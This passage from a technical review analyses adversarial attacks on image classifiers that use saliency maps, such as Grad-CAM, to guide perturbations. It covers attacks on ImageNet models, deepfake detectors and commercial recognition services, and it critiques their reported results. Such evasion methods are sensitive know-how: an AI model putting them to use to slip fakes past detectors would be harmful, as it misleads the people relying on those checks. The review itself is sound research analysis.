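On some proxies the added term is simpler than it looks. ResNet-50 ends with the same two operations that CAM requires, so at its last convolutional layer the weight of feature map $k$ is the constant $w^y_k/Z$. Wherever both maps are positive, they differ by

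$$L^y_{ij}(x+\delta) - L^y_{ij}(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w^y_k\big(A^k_{ij}(x+\delta) - A^k_{ij}(x)\big)$$

The change in the map is the change in the features, weighted by their importance to one class and added up, so opposite changes cancel out. If two features have equal weights and one rises by 3 while the other falls by 3, the map stays the same even though the features have changed considerably.

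Wu and colleagues report that their attack beat the best existing ones on ImageNet classifiers, both with full access and in transfer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) got much less favourable results for it in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, which compared over a hundred transfer attacks under uniform conditions, most with ResNet-50 as the proxy. They used 1,000 images, ten steps and a limit of 16 grey levels per pixel value. Wu and colleagues' attack fooled Inception-v3 on 19.2% of the images. I-FGSM, another name for the simple BIM attack that Xiang and colleagues adapted, fooled it on 17.7% without using a map. MI-FGSM, which is I-FGSM with momentum, fooled it on 37.4%.

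The results on defended targets look the same. Against HGD, a defence that cleans the image before classification, Wu and colleagues' attack succeeded 6.2% of the time, I-FGSM 5.9% and MI-FGSM 17.9%. On an adversarially trained network, all three succeeded about 40% of the time. Hardly any attack in the benchmark had a lower success rate on that network, so most of these successes are probably errors that the network makes without an attack.

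The benchmark normally adds momentum to attacks with a new objective, unless they come with their own optimisation procedure. If Wu and colleagues' attack ran without momentum, the right comparison is I-FGSM, and the map term added 1.5 points on Inception-v3. If it ran with momentum, the map term made the attack much worse. But the result was so close to I-FGSM's on nearly every network that the map term may also have had too small a weight in this test to matter. Wu and colleagues might get better results by tuning the attack themselves.

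### Weighting each step by the proxy's saliency map

A saliency map can also set how far each pixel moves, which makes it a kind of soft mask. Ho, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MS-GAGA*, use one in this way against deepfake detectors, classifiers that label a face as real or fake. Their map is the size of the loss gradient at each pixel value rather than a class-activation map:

$$M = |\nabla_x J(x, y)|$$

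Where BIM moves every pixel value by the same amount, here $\alpha$, Ho and colleagues multiply each step by the map:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\big) \odot M$$

At the first step, $x_t$ is still the original image, so the sign and the magnitude come from the same gradient. Their product is that gradient, which makes the step an ordinary gradient step, $\alpha\nabla_x J$. The map only restores the magnitudes that the sign function removed. At later steps, the sign comes from the gradient at the current image and the magnitude from the gradient at the original image.

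Suppose three pixel values have gradients of 0.9, −0.3 and 0.05, and $\alpha$ is 2. A sign step changes them by 2, −2 and 2, and a weighted step changes them by 1.8, −0.6 and 0.1. The total absolute change falls from 6 to 2.5. Unless the attacker increases $\alpha$, the weighted attack will be less visible and weaker, whether or not the map highlights the right places.

In MS-GAGA, the weighted attack is one of two streams. The other combines PGD with momentum, small shifts and random resizing of the image, and gradients from several proxies. It also penalizes visible change and searches for the smallest perturbation that works. For each image, a selection stage checks the candidates against the black-box detectors and keeps the more successful and less visible one, so the complete method does use some queries.

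Ho and colleagues tested it on 1,403 fake portraits, with ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 as targets. For each target, the proxies were EfficientNet-B0, Inception-v3 and the other target network. An SSIM of 1 means the image is identical to the original.

| Attack | ResNet-50 fooled | DenseNet-121 fooled | Average SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-weighted stream | 43.8% | 35.1% | 0.821 |
| Other stream | 98.2% | 97.6% | 0.675 |
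| Both, with selection | 99.6% | 98.8% | 0.690 |

Adding the weighted stream raised success by only 1.2 to 1.4 points and SSIM by 0.015. The gain may not come from the map, since any second attack would give the selection stage another candidate.

The large gap between the two streams doesn't show that the map does harm either, because the streams differ in almost every component and the weighted stream takes its gradient from a single proxy. Ho and colleagues didn't isolate the map's effect by running the weighted stream without it while holding the total change equal. Smaller steps alone could explain the higher SSIM, which they attribute to the saliency-guided stream.

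### Whether the map causes the transfer

AoA provides the best evidence that a map objective improves transfer, since Chen and colleagues changed the loss and kept the budget fixed. But a lower score, disturbed features and a changed map tend to occur together, and an attack can change the map as a side effect. Chen and colleagues note that earlier researchers cited a changed heat map as evidence of a successful attack, even though none of their attacks included the map in its loss.

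For a CAM, the overlap with the ordinary objective is exact. If no cell is negative, the suppress loss equals the class score times the number of cells, and the boundary loss equals the difference between two class scores times the same number. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which inspired the boundary loss, reduces the same difference. These equalities don't hold for SGLRP, but its starting values also come from the class probabilities, so changing its map is still not independent of changing the prediction.

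Chen and colleagues' own comparison gives little support to the idea that attacks transfer better because they move the map. The distract loss, the only one that depends on location, transferred no better than the suppress loss, and the best single loss ignored location. The logarithm accounted for the difference between 38% and 54%. The comparison did not include a loss that applied the same logarithm to the two class scores instead of the two maps, so part of AoA's lead might come from the form of the loss.

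The results on adversarially trained networks are also hard to reconcile with the idea that AoA works through shared maps. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier finding that different networks rely on different image regions, especially if they are adversarially trained. If AoA worked through shared regions, its advantage should shrink on such targets. With scaled copies and ResNet50 as the proxy, AoA's success rate was 13 points higher than PGD's on the ordinary InceptionV3 and 22 points higher on the adversarially trained one. On the noise-removing ResNeXt101, it was half a point higher. These gains aren't strictly comparable because the success rates started at different levels, but the larger gain on the adversarially trained InceptionV3 is not what we would expect if AoA relied on shared regions.

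Researchers also disagree about whether an attack changes the target's map in the same way as the proxy's. Chen and colleagues show one picture in which several networks' maps scatter similarly after an attack on ResNet50. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation* (2023), however, finds that the maps of attacked images differ between proxy and target, and attributes poor transfer to this difference.

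Attacks that disturb features without computing a map are useful for comparison. *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* introduces TAP, which increases the distance between the features of the clean and altered images and smooths the noise. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability With an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) introduces ILA, which takes a finished adversarial image and increases its effect at one chosen layer. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2023) keep the objective unchanged and correct each gradient using the gradients of nearby images (GRA).

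Two other attacks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark are closer to Grad-CAM because they weight each feature by its importance, though neither measures how far a heat map has moved. The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) suppresses the proxy's features in proportion to their gradients, averaged over copies of the image with random pixels masked. The random patch attack (RPA) does the same but masks patches of various sizes. The table gives their success rates in the benchmark with ResNet-50 as the proxy.

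| Attack | What it adds to a plain iterative attack | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | nothing | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | momentum | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | distance between Grad-CAM maps | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| ILA | feature distance at one layer | 33.4% | 12.8% |
| TAP | feature distance at all layers, smoother noise | 64.8% | 15.2% |
| FIA | importance-weighted features | 40.2% | 12.6% |
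| RPA | importance-weighted features, patch masks | 76.3% | 35.9% |
| GRA | gradients of nearby images | 81.9% | 46.3% |

TAP fooled Inception-v3 more than three times as often as Wu and colleagues' attack, so an attack that disturbs features broadly can transfer well without a map. TAP was much less successful against the vision transformer (ViT), where it barely beat the momentum attack and RPA succeeded more than twice as often. FIA and RPA differ mainly in how they estimate the weights, yet RPA was nearly twice as successful as FIA on Inception-v3 and almost three times as successful on ViT.

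This supports part of Wu and colleagues' reasoning. Choosing features by importance seems to help when the target belongs to a different family, if the attacker averages out what is peculiar to the proxy. A single Grad-CAM map doesn't include this averaging. Importance weights aren't necessary, though, since GRA scores higher without them.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless list attention maps among the objectives that can improve transfer. One attack in their benchmark, the Multi-Feature Attention Attack, combines gradients from several layers into guidance maps and did far better than Wu and colleagues' attack. But it also disturbs different layers, so it is equally unclear how much the maps contributed to its success. *ALDA* is similarly hard to interpret because it uses Grad-CAM both to correct each step in advance and to vary the image, and reports an average gain of about 3.6% for the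 full method.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by keeping an attack's feature term but shuffling its importance weights. If the shuffled version transferred equally well, the benefit would come from disturbing features in general. A second version could keep the weights but apply them to the total evidence for the class, ignoring where in the image it lies. If this version transferred as well as the one using the full map, the location of the evidence would not matter. Both versions would have to lower the proxy's true-class score by the same amount as the original attack, since a stronger attack on the proxy may transfer better for that reason alone.

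## Combining the maps of several proxies

A map from one proxy highlights both regions that most classifiers would use and regions that matter only to that proxy, without distinguishing between them. An attacker can compare maps from several proxies to find the regions highlighted in all of them, which are more likely to matter to the target. A region highlighted in only one map could be peculiar to that proxy, or it could be a relevant region that the other proxies don't use.

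### Union, intersection and average

An attacker with several proxies can take the union of their masks, as Xiang and colleagues propose. They would compute a Grad-CAM mask $B^{(u)}$ on each of $U$ proxies, add the masks up, and let the attack change every pixel that at least one proxy marks:

$$B_{ij} = 1 \iff \sum_{u=1}^{U} B^{(u)}_{ij} \ge 1$$

They reason that the union probably contains everything the target depends on. They would also use all the proxies to make the starting image, adding up the proxies' errors before taking the gradient. They expect this to save queries, because a perturbation that works on several networks is more likely to work on another. They didn't test either idea, and the saving they expect comes only from the starting image, since the larger mask by itself would require more queries for each gradient estimate.

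The intersection keeps only the pixels that every proxy marks. For a weighted average, the attacker combines the heat maps and then thresholds the result.

Suppose an image has eight equal regions. Proxy 1's map has the values 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 in regions 1 to 4, and Proxy 2's has 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7. Both maps are zero in regions 5 to 8. The threshold is 0.5, and the target depends equally on regions 2, 3 and 4. The last column of the table assumes a 224-by-224-pixel image and groups of 20 values, as in Xiang and colleagues' gradient estimation.

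| Mask | Regions kept | Share of image | Target's regions covered | Queries per gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy 1 alone | 1, 2, 3 | 37.5% | 2 of 3 | 5,645 |
| Proxy 2 alone | 2, 3, 4 | 37.5% | 3 of 3 | 5,645 |
| Union | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 50% | 3 of 3 | 7,526 |
| Intersection | 2, 3 | 25% | 2 of 3 | 3,763 |
| Equal average | 1, 2, 3 | 37.5% | 2 of 3 | 5,645 |

The intersection wastes no queries on regions that the target ignores, but it excludes region 4. The union includes every region but takes twice as many queries as the intersection. The average keeps region 1, which the target ignores, and drops region 4, which the target uses. An average doesn't require the proxies to agree, so Proxy 1's value of 1.0 is enough to put region 1 over the threshold without a contribution from Proxy 2. Proxy 2's value of 0.7 is too low to do the same for region 4. Proxy 2 alone would have been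 the best choice here, but the attacker can't know that beforehand.

Adding proxies can never shrink the union or enlarge the intersection. Suppose each proxy has an 80% chance of marking a region that the target uses and a 20% chance of marking any other region, independently of the other proxies. With three proxies, the union covers 99% of the target's regions but also 49% of the rest, while the intersection covers 51% of the target's regions and 1% of the rest. A majority vote, which only requires changing the threshold in the formula above from 1 to 2, covers 90% of the target's regions and 10% of the rest. Real proxies aren't independent, however. Three convolutional networks may all miss the same region, and no way of combining their maps would recover it.

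Neither Xiang and colleagues nor the three later papers discussed below compare these masks in a query attack. The later papers use combined maps mainly in transfer attacks or to train a generator. In those uses, a larger region doesn't require more queries per step, so its main drawback is visible noise.

### The CAM ensemble attack

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhance Stealthiness and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, use a soft version of the union. They compute maps on three proxies (WideResNet101, Inception v2 and ResNet34) and take the highest value at each pixel. In the example above, this would give 1.0, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 for the first four regions. They choose proxies whose maps cover large areas, which also favours coverage over precision.

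A fourth proxy, ResNet50, supplies the gradient. With $M$ for the pooled map and $g_t$ for the gradient direction, one step is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \lambda w \alpha\, M \odot \mathrm{sign}(g_t)$$

The attack computes $g_t$ as in VMI-FGSM, a version of the momentum attack that also uses gradients from nearby images. For untargeted attacks, $\lambda$ is 0.75 and $w$ is 2. If the map's highest value is 1, pixels with that value therefore move by $1.5\alpha$ per step, while pixels with a value of 0.1 move by $0.15\alpha$.

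Xia and colleagues tested the attack on 13 ImageNet classifiers, changing each pixel value by at most 16 grey levels. After ten steps, it fooled them 66.5% of the time on average, against 54.8% for VMI-FGSM, the best of the existing attacks they tried. Four of the 13 targets had also served as proxies. On the other nine, the averages were 63.0% and 50.4%, a slightly larger lead. The vision transformer was the hardest target for both attacks, with success rates of 33% and 23%.

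However, ten steps is an early point to compare the attacks. The basic step $\alpha$ was 1/500 of the brightness range, or about half a grey level, so an ordinary attack needs 31 steps to use its full budget of 16 levels. The pixels with the highest map values move $1.5\alpha$ per step and need only 21. Xia and colleagues report that their attack levels off at around 20 steps, about ten sooner than the others, as expected from the step sizes alone.

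The paper's step-by-step results support this reading. (It labels the target ResNet50, but the values at ten steps match those it gives elsewhere for WideResNet50.) After ten steps, the new attack reached 83.3% and VMI-FGSM 70.0%. Both stood at 86.7% after 20 steps, and the new attack led by less than one point after 26. On this target, the new attack reaches about the same result as VMI-FGSM in fewer steps.

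A control that gave every pixel the same enlarged step would isolate the map's effect. Xia and colleagues report a control with equal steps and an average success rate of 53.2%, but its results on all 13 targets are identical to those of VNI-FGSM, another existing attack, so it seems to be that attack with its ordinary step size. They also tried random weights, but report success rates of exactly 0% on six targets, which look more like missing results than failed attacks, and between 16% and 50% on most of the others.

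The closest comparison of one map with several is a test in which the same network supplied both the gradient and the map. The results for the same six targets were again zero. On the remaining six, not counting ResNet50 itself, the average was 40%, against 63% for the full method. That is a large difference, but taking the maximum over three maps also raises the weights, which makes the steps larger. A fair test would rescale the pooled map so that both versions change the picture by the same total amount.

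Whether the new attack is less visible than existing ones depends on when they are compared. When Xia and colleagues adjusted the attacks to reach similar success rates, averaging 71%, theirs changed the picture less than VMI-FGSM did. The total squared change was 13% lower, and SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, was 0.85 instead of 0.81. They describe this as close to TPGD, the least visible attack in their comparison, but 0.85 is halfway between VMI-FGSM's SSIM and TPGD's 0.89. TPGD also fooled only 37% of the targets. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that in the early steps, where the new attack has its clearest lead, its noise is more visible than that of existing attacks because its weighted steps are larger.

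They also tested a version aimed at a chosen label, using maps for that label and $w = 4$, so the pixels with the highest map values move by $3\alpha$. Its average success rate was 66.3% after 11 steps, against 42.7% for VMI-FGSM. But they count an attack as successful if ResNet50, the proxy, gives the chosen label and the target gives any wrong label, so these figures don't show how often the target gave the chosen label.

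### A joint map for training a generator

The attack in *Latent Danger Zone* averages a convolutional network's map with a vision transformer's. Li, Wang and colleagues use the result to train an image generator, so that it learns in advance where both kinds of network are vulnerable. The training has four steps:

1. They run white-box attacks on VGG-16 and ViT-Base and keep each clean picture together with its altered copies.
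2. They take maps from several layers of each network and add them up, with more weight on deeper layers. With three layers, the weights would be 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.
3. They average the two networks' maps into a joint map.
4. They train a latent diffusion model, a generator that works on a compressed version of the picture and learns by removing noise from it. Extra loss terms reward it for matching its own attention to the joint map and for perturbing the places where that map is hot.

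The average in the third step gives each network a weight proportional to the mean heat of its map. With $A_1$ and $A_2$ for the maps and $s_1$ and $s_2$ for their means, the joint map is

$$A = \frac{s_1 A_1 + s_2 A_2}{s_1 + s_2}$$

Both maps are first scaled to run from 0 to 1, so a high mean indicates that the heat covers much of the picture. If VGG-16's map is concentrated on a dog's face and has a mean of 0.1, while the transformer's covers the whole dog and has a mean of 0.3, the transformer's map gets three quarters of the weight. This makes the joint map broad, but a map's breadth doesn't indicate whether it suits the target. Li, Wang and colleagues describe the joint map as showing the regions important to both networks. But as in the example with eight regions, an average also keeps regions that are strong in only one map.

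A further loss term is meant to keep the parts of the picture with low activation unchanged. As the paper defines it, the term compares the clean picture with the altered copy from the first step. Training can't change either picture, so the term has no effect on the generator unless the code differs from the paper.

During the attack, the generator works without a map. It produces several candidates at each step, and the attack keeps the most damaging one, using at most 1,000 queries per picture. The table gives the results on ImageNet pictures, with changes limited to 16 grey levels. Among the competing attacks, MCG-Attack needed the fewest queries.

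| Target | Success (average queries) | MCG-Attack | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100.0% (3.3) | 96.7% (32.0) | 93.7% |
| DenseNet-169 | 97.6% (3.7) | 94.6% (60.9) | 93.7% |
| Inception-V3 | 98.1% (3.0) | 92.0% (74.0) | 93.7% |
| Swin-T | 95.3% (16.7) | 85.4% (157.6) | 57.1% |
| ViT-S | 96.3% (15.8) | 90.6% (83.9) | 48.7% |
| DeiT-Base | 97.2% (1.0) | 67.6% (144.4) | 47.1% |

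The first three targets are convolutional networks and the last three are vision transformers. In untargeted attacks, the generator did almost as well on the transformers as on the convolutional networks. The median was one query on every target, so the first image was usually enough. In targeted attacks, the success rate was still much lower on the transformers, at around half, compared with about 94% on the convolutional networks.

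Li, Wang and colleagues write that they score each candidate by querying the target, but in their pseudocode the search uses proxies and the target receives one picture per round. The low query counts fit the pseudocode better. If the attack ran that way, much of the search took place on the proxies and isn't included in the counts.

None of this shows what the joint map contributes. The closest comparison without the map is CDMA, an earlier diffusion-based attack that Li, Wang and colleagues trained using VGG-16 alone. On CIFAR-10, their generator succeeded in 95.3% of attacks on the three transformers, compared with 92.2% for CDMA, and both succeeded in 99% of attacks on convolutional networks. Their generator needed more queries than CDMA on two of the three transformers and fewer on the third. A transformer's map would be expected to help against other transformers, which is where the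 three-point gain appeared. But unlike CDMA's generator, theirs also learned from pictures altered to fool a transformer, and those pictures could account for the gain without any map.

The same doubt applies to a comparison with attacks that send no queries. With VGG-16 as the named proxy, the generator fooled transformers 81.1% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the best competitor, but it did no better than that competitor on convolutional networks. The competitor used only VGG-16, and Li, Wang and colleagues don't say whether their generator's training still included ViT-Base in this test.

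Their ablation varies the weight of the loss term that aligns the generator's attention with the joint map. Raising the weight from 0 to 1 lowered the success rate, raising it to 5 gave the best result, and at 10 and 20 the attack generally did worse again. So the guidance helped only within a narrow range of weights. They measured this on VGG and ViT, the two kinds of network that had supplied the maps, so it is a poor test of whether the guidance carries over to other kinds. They didn't train a generator on VGG-16's map alone or on the transformer's alone. They offer a theorem that a joint map always does at least as well as a single one, but the proof assumes that changes do more damage where the two maps agree, and that assumption still needs evidence.

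Generating five candidates per step instead of one raised the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 72.9% to 92.9% and reduced the average number of queries from 10.7 to 5.8.

### Attacking what the proxies overlook

In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the regions that a combined mask would normally exclude. They argue that networks of the same family rely on similar regions but that convolutional networks and transformers do not, so the regions that matter little to one family are likely to be the ones the other relies on.

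To test the premise, Zou and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and replaced the area that ResNet-18's map marks with random noise. As they enlarged the noisy area, the accuracy of convolutional networks fell by up to 30%, while that of vision transformers fell by less than 10%. This fits the argument, but transformers may simply cope better with missing patches anywhere in the image. Adding noise to a random area of the same size would have distinguished the two explanations. They were surprised that the maps of both families overlapped heavily on the masked pictures. The networks seem to rely on the same areas once the most obvious evidence is gone.

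Their attack, NAMEA, uses four small proxies, two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and Inception-v3) and two transformers (ViT-T and DeiT-T). Before each of its ten steps, it goes through 16 rounds with one randomly chosen proxy in each, and computes two gradients per round. The first is an ordinary gradient on the current picture. For the second, the attack computes the proxy's Grad-CAM map, fills every pixel with a value of at least 0.6 with noise, and takes the gradient on what is left. This shows how to disturb the evidence that the proxy would use if it couldn't see its favourite region. With $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the two gradients after the last round and $B$ for the mask of hot pixels, the attack then steps in the direction

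$$\mathrm{sign}\big(g_1 + g_2 \odot (1 - B)\big)$$

Inside the hot region, the attack uses only the ordinary gradient. Outside it, adding the second gradient can reverse the direction in which a pixel value moves. If a pixel value there has $g_1 = -0.2$ and $g_2 = 0.5$, the sum is 0.3, so the attack raises the value instead of lowering it. Because of the sign function, pixel values move by the same amount in both regions, but the map affects the direction in which those outside the hot region move.

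Zou and colleagues compared NAMEA with six other attacks that use several proxies, on nine vision transformers and eight convolutional networks that had not served as proxies. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 grey levels. The table gives average success rates for two underlying attacks, I-FGSM and a stronger one that adds momentum and random resizing.

| Underlying attack | Targets | Averaging the proxies' outputs | Best of the six | NAMEA |
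|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Transformers | 20.3% | 32.9% | 46.7% |
| I-FGSM | Convolutional | 27.6% | 42.3% | 51.0% |
| Momentum and resizing | Transformers | 50.0% | 72.1% | 77.5% |
| Momentum and resizing | Convolutional | 63.5% | 78.5% | 83.7% |

NAMEA's lead on transformers drops from 14 points to 5 with the stronger underlying attack, so its gains partly overlap with those of that attack. NAMEA is also slow, taking 0.91 seconds per picture against 0.03 for simple averaging, though SMER, the best competitor in the lower half of the table, takes 0.70. Zou and colleagues tested whether the gain came merely from computing gradients on more versions of each picture, and NAMEA still did better when SMER was given equally many randomly transformed copies.

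They also sent 100 altered pictures to each of three commercial recognition services. The correct label was missing from the top five answers for 55 pictures at Google, 53 at Alibaba and 64 at Baidu. For SMER, the counts were 52, 48 and 61. These differences are too small to show which attack is better with only 100 pictures per service.

The choice of proxies made a larger difference than the new gradient. The next table shows NAMEA's average success with I-FGSM for different mixtures.

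| Proxies | Transformers fooled | Convolutional networks fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 3 convolutional | 13.4% | 41.8% |
| 3 convolutional, 1 transformer | 34.3% | 54.1% |
| 2 convolutional, 2 transformers | 46.7% | 51.0% |
| 1 convolutional, 3 transformers | 52.1% | 48.4% |
| 3 transformers | 41.1% | 26.6% |

Adding one small transformer to three convolutional networks raised success against transformers by 21 points. Adding ResNet-18 to three transformers had a similar effect on success against convolutional networks.

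The first row also fits poorly with Zou and colleagues' explanation. If transformers relied on the regions that convolutional networks neglect, an attack with only convolutional proxies should gain a lot against transformers by using those regions. Yet NAMEA beat the best competitor by only 2.1 points against transformers, compared with 5.7 points against convolutional targets. The neglected regions evidently contain something useful, but the overlapping maps of the masked pictures suggest that it may be secondary evidence that all the networks use.

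NAMEA appears to contradict the advice to perturb the salient region, and one of its ablations comes close to testing that advice directly. Removing the second gradient left an attack on the whole picture that used only ordinary gradients, and average success fell by 9.2 points. It fell by 7.4 points without the first gradient, when the attack changed nothing inside the hot region. Perturbing only the cold regions therefore worked slightly better than the ordinary attack on the whole picture. The threshold of 0.6 probably put most of the picture in the cold regions, so the attack could still change most of it. Xiang and colleagues' searches outside the mask also succeeded more often than not.

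But the full attack beat both reduced versions, so the two kinds of region complement each other, at least in a transfer attack, which needs no extra queries to perturb the whole picture. A query attack usually needs more queries to search a larger area, so a mask can still be worthwhile even if it excludes places where the target is vulnerable. The results on mixed proxies suggest that an attacker who builds a mask from several maps should take them from both families, since maps from three closely related networks may add little to the map from one. None of these four papers tested such a mask.

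## Targeted attacks and maps that move during the attack

An attack guided by a proxy network's map can fail even when the proxy and the unseen classifier have nearly the same map for the clean photograph. A targeted attack has to create evidence for a class that isn't in the picture, so the two networks' maps for that class have no common object to highlight. The perturbation also changes the maps, so one computed on the clean photograph may be out of date before the attack ends.

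### A class with no object in the picture

Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) illustrate the first problem in *Everywhere Attack*. Using VGG16 as the proxy, they altered a photograph to get it classified as a "marmoset", a small monkey. VGG16's Grad-CAM map for "marmoset" was hottest on the lower part of a flower crown. The maps of the three target models, Inception-v3, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, were hot in quite different places. ResNet50's, for example, was hot at the lower right. The attack failed on all three models.

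The remedy is to spread evidence for the chosen class all over the image, so that some of it falls where the target's map has high values. At each step, the attack divides the current image into a 4 by 4 grid and picks nine of the 16 blocks at random. For each block, it makes an extra image that shows only that block, in its original position, and fills the rest with the dataset's average colour. It then computes one gradient towards the chosen class from all ten images. A block of a 299-by-299-pixel image is about 75 pixels wide, so in each extra image the perturbation has to raise the "marmoset" score using only a sixteenth of the picture. Over 200 steps, the proxy processes 2,000 images instead of 200.

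The method does seem to add several objects to the image. When Zeng and colleagues started from a plain grey image and targeted the class "chickadee", the ordinary attack produced one large bird, while the new attack produced at least four small ones.

They added the scheme to six existing attacks and tested them on 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 16 grey levels. The table covers three of the six. The cross-entropy attack raises the probability of the chosen class, the Logit attack raises its raw score, and CFM also mixes in features from other images during the computation. Each cell gives the average targeted success rate on four target classifiers, first without the scheme and then with it.

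| Proxy | Cross-entropy | Logit | CFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21.1% → 36.8% | 38.6% → 49.7% | 60.9% → 69.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 8.7% → 30.5% | 24.2% → 38.5% | 51.6% → 61.4% |
| VGG16 | 0.2% → 10.2% | 7.7% → 15.2% | 17.7% → 26.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 1.5% → 6.0% | 2.1% → 8.4% | 12.7% → 26.8% |

Zeng and colleagues report relative improvements of 28.8% to 300% for the Logit attack, which amount to between 6 and 14 percentage points. The choice of proxy and underlying attack matters more. For example, the plain Logit attack with ResNet50 as the proxy succeeds more than twice as often as the improved version with VGG16.

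The scheme also helped when the chosen class was the one that seemed least likely for the image. With ResNet50 as the proxy, it raised the Logit attack's average success rate from 25.8% to 36.1%, and from 8.2% to 18.3% against three vision transformers. On Google's commercial recognition service, it raised the Logit attack's successes from 6 to 11 images out of 100 and CFM's from 26 to 47. The Logit gain on Google's service could be chance, but the CFM gain is too large for that. An image counted as a success if the chosen label, or one close to it in meaning, appeared anywhere in Google's list of answers.

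### Whether the mismatch causes the failures

Zeng and colleagues measured the mismatch on 200 images. They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and kept the pixels above two thirds. With $P$ for the proxy's hot region and $T$ for the target's, they define coverage as

$$C = \frac{|T \cap P|}{|T|}$$

which is the share of the target's region that the proxy's region covers. The next table sets coverage beside the success rate of the cross-entropy attack with VGG16 as the proxy, again without and with the scheme.

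| Target | Coverage | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.378 → 0.645 | 0.3% → 16.4% |
| DenseNet121 | 0.383 → 0.638 | 0.5% → 15.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.251 → 0.504 | 0.0% → 1.8% |

Coverage $C$ and success rise together, but coverage also rises whenever the proxy's hot region $P$ grows. If the two regions were unrelated, $C$ would on average equal the share of the image that $P$ covers. An attack that adds evidence across the whole image should enlarge $P$, but Zeng and colleagues don't report its size. Coverage rose by 25 to 27 points on all three targets, which is what we would expect if the regions were unrelated and $P$ had grown by a quarter of the image.

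Good coverage also isn't enough. With the scheme, the proxy's region covered almost two thirds of ResNet50's, yet five attacks in six still failed.

The mismatch could even be a result of the failure. Evidence for a class adds the same amount to ResNet50's score wherever it lies in the image. ResNet50's map was probably hot elsewhere because the perturbation on the flower crown didn't activate its marmoset features; if it had, the map would have been hot there. Rescaling the map then makes faint, accidental evidence in another corner look as strong as evidence from a real marmoset.

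Zeng and colleagues offer a second explanation that doesn't involve the maps. An ordinary attack may depend on interactions between distant parts of the image, which earlier work associates with poor transfer. An attack that has to succeed within single blocks can't rely on those interactions. They didn't test whether location matters, though they could have, because their targets are open networks. The test would have planted the chosen class in a single region, placed either where the target's own map was hot or at random.

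*RaPA* (2025) describes a different kind of attack, which randomly prunes the proxy's parameters. In two example pictures, the maps for the chosen class looked more alike on the proxy (ResNet-50) and the target (ResNet-18) than they did with competing attacks. The method isn't designed to cover more regions, so similar maps may simply accompany successful transfer.

For an attacker who wants a mask, the map of the chosen class on a clean image is a poor guide, because it shows at best faint resemblances. The object that is really there is an alternative. *CAMERAS* (2021) takes this approach with full access to the network. It pushes the image towards its least likely class and penalises changes outside the salient region:

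$$\min_{p}\; J(x+p,\, y_{\text{least}}) + 50\,\|p \odot (1-\Psi)\|_2$$

Here $p$ is the perturbation, $J$ the error on the least likely class and $\Psi$ the saliency map. The penalty discourages changes elsewhere but doesn't forbid them. The map comes from the network under attack, so the method doesn't test whether a proxy's map would work as well.

### How an attack changes the maps

Class-activation maps that agree on a clean image may shift during an attack. *Advancing Generalized Transfer Attack with Initialization Derived Bilevel Optimization* (2024) shows this with a photograph of a shower cap, for which several target networks had similar maps. After one transfer attack, Inception-v3 still classified the photograph correctly, and the maps of Inception-ResNet-v2 and DenseNet stayed on the same region. After the paper's proposed attack, all the targets misclassified the photograph,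 and their maps had moved to similar new regions.

How the map changes depends on the attack and on which class the map is for. *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2021) compared two attacks on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. PGD, which changes every pixel slightly, badly distorted the Grad-CAM map for the true class, and the map for the new, wrong class ended up roughly where the true class's map had been. An attack that makes large changes to a few pixels left the true class's map almost unchanged, while the wrong class's map either concentrated on the altered pixels or shifted away from them.

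A fixed mask might therefore stay useful longer than expected. After PGD, the decision still depended on the original region, and recomputing the map for the true class would have replaced a usable mask with a distorted one. After the pixel attack, recomputing the map would have changed little. Xiang and colleagues' random search also changes single pixels strongly, so its mask may stay valid for the same reason. But Kotyan and Vargas give only example pictures from one network, which they attacked directly.

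Larger perturbations move the map further. *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM* (2022) measures the difference between the clean and attacked maps with a score based on structural similarity. The mean shift was 0.127 at the smallest perturbation, then 0.220, 0.241 and 0.251 as the perturbation grew, so the smallest perturbation caused about half of the largest shift. The map of VGG16, Xiang and colleagues' usual proxy, shifted less than those of the other networks, but a stable proxy map is only useful if the target's map is stable too.

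An attack can also succeed without changing the map much. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) finds that Grad-CAM maps stay very similar under DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The map often changes little when an attack fails, too. In *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022), failed PGD attacks left the true class's map close to the clean one, while a stronger attack dispersed it. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment* (2025) shows the same for transfer attacks on ResNet-101 and a vision transformer. Images made on an ordinary proxy left the targets' maps close to the clean ones, while images made on a proxy trained to share features with another network disrupted them.

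Updating the mask from the proxy's map during an attack can make it match the target's map less well. If a perturbation works on the proxy but not on the target, the proxy's map moves and the target's doesn't, so the old map may be the better match.

### Block shuffle and rotation

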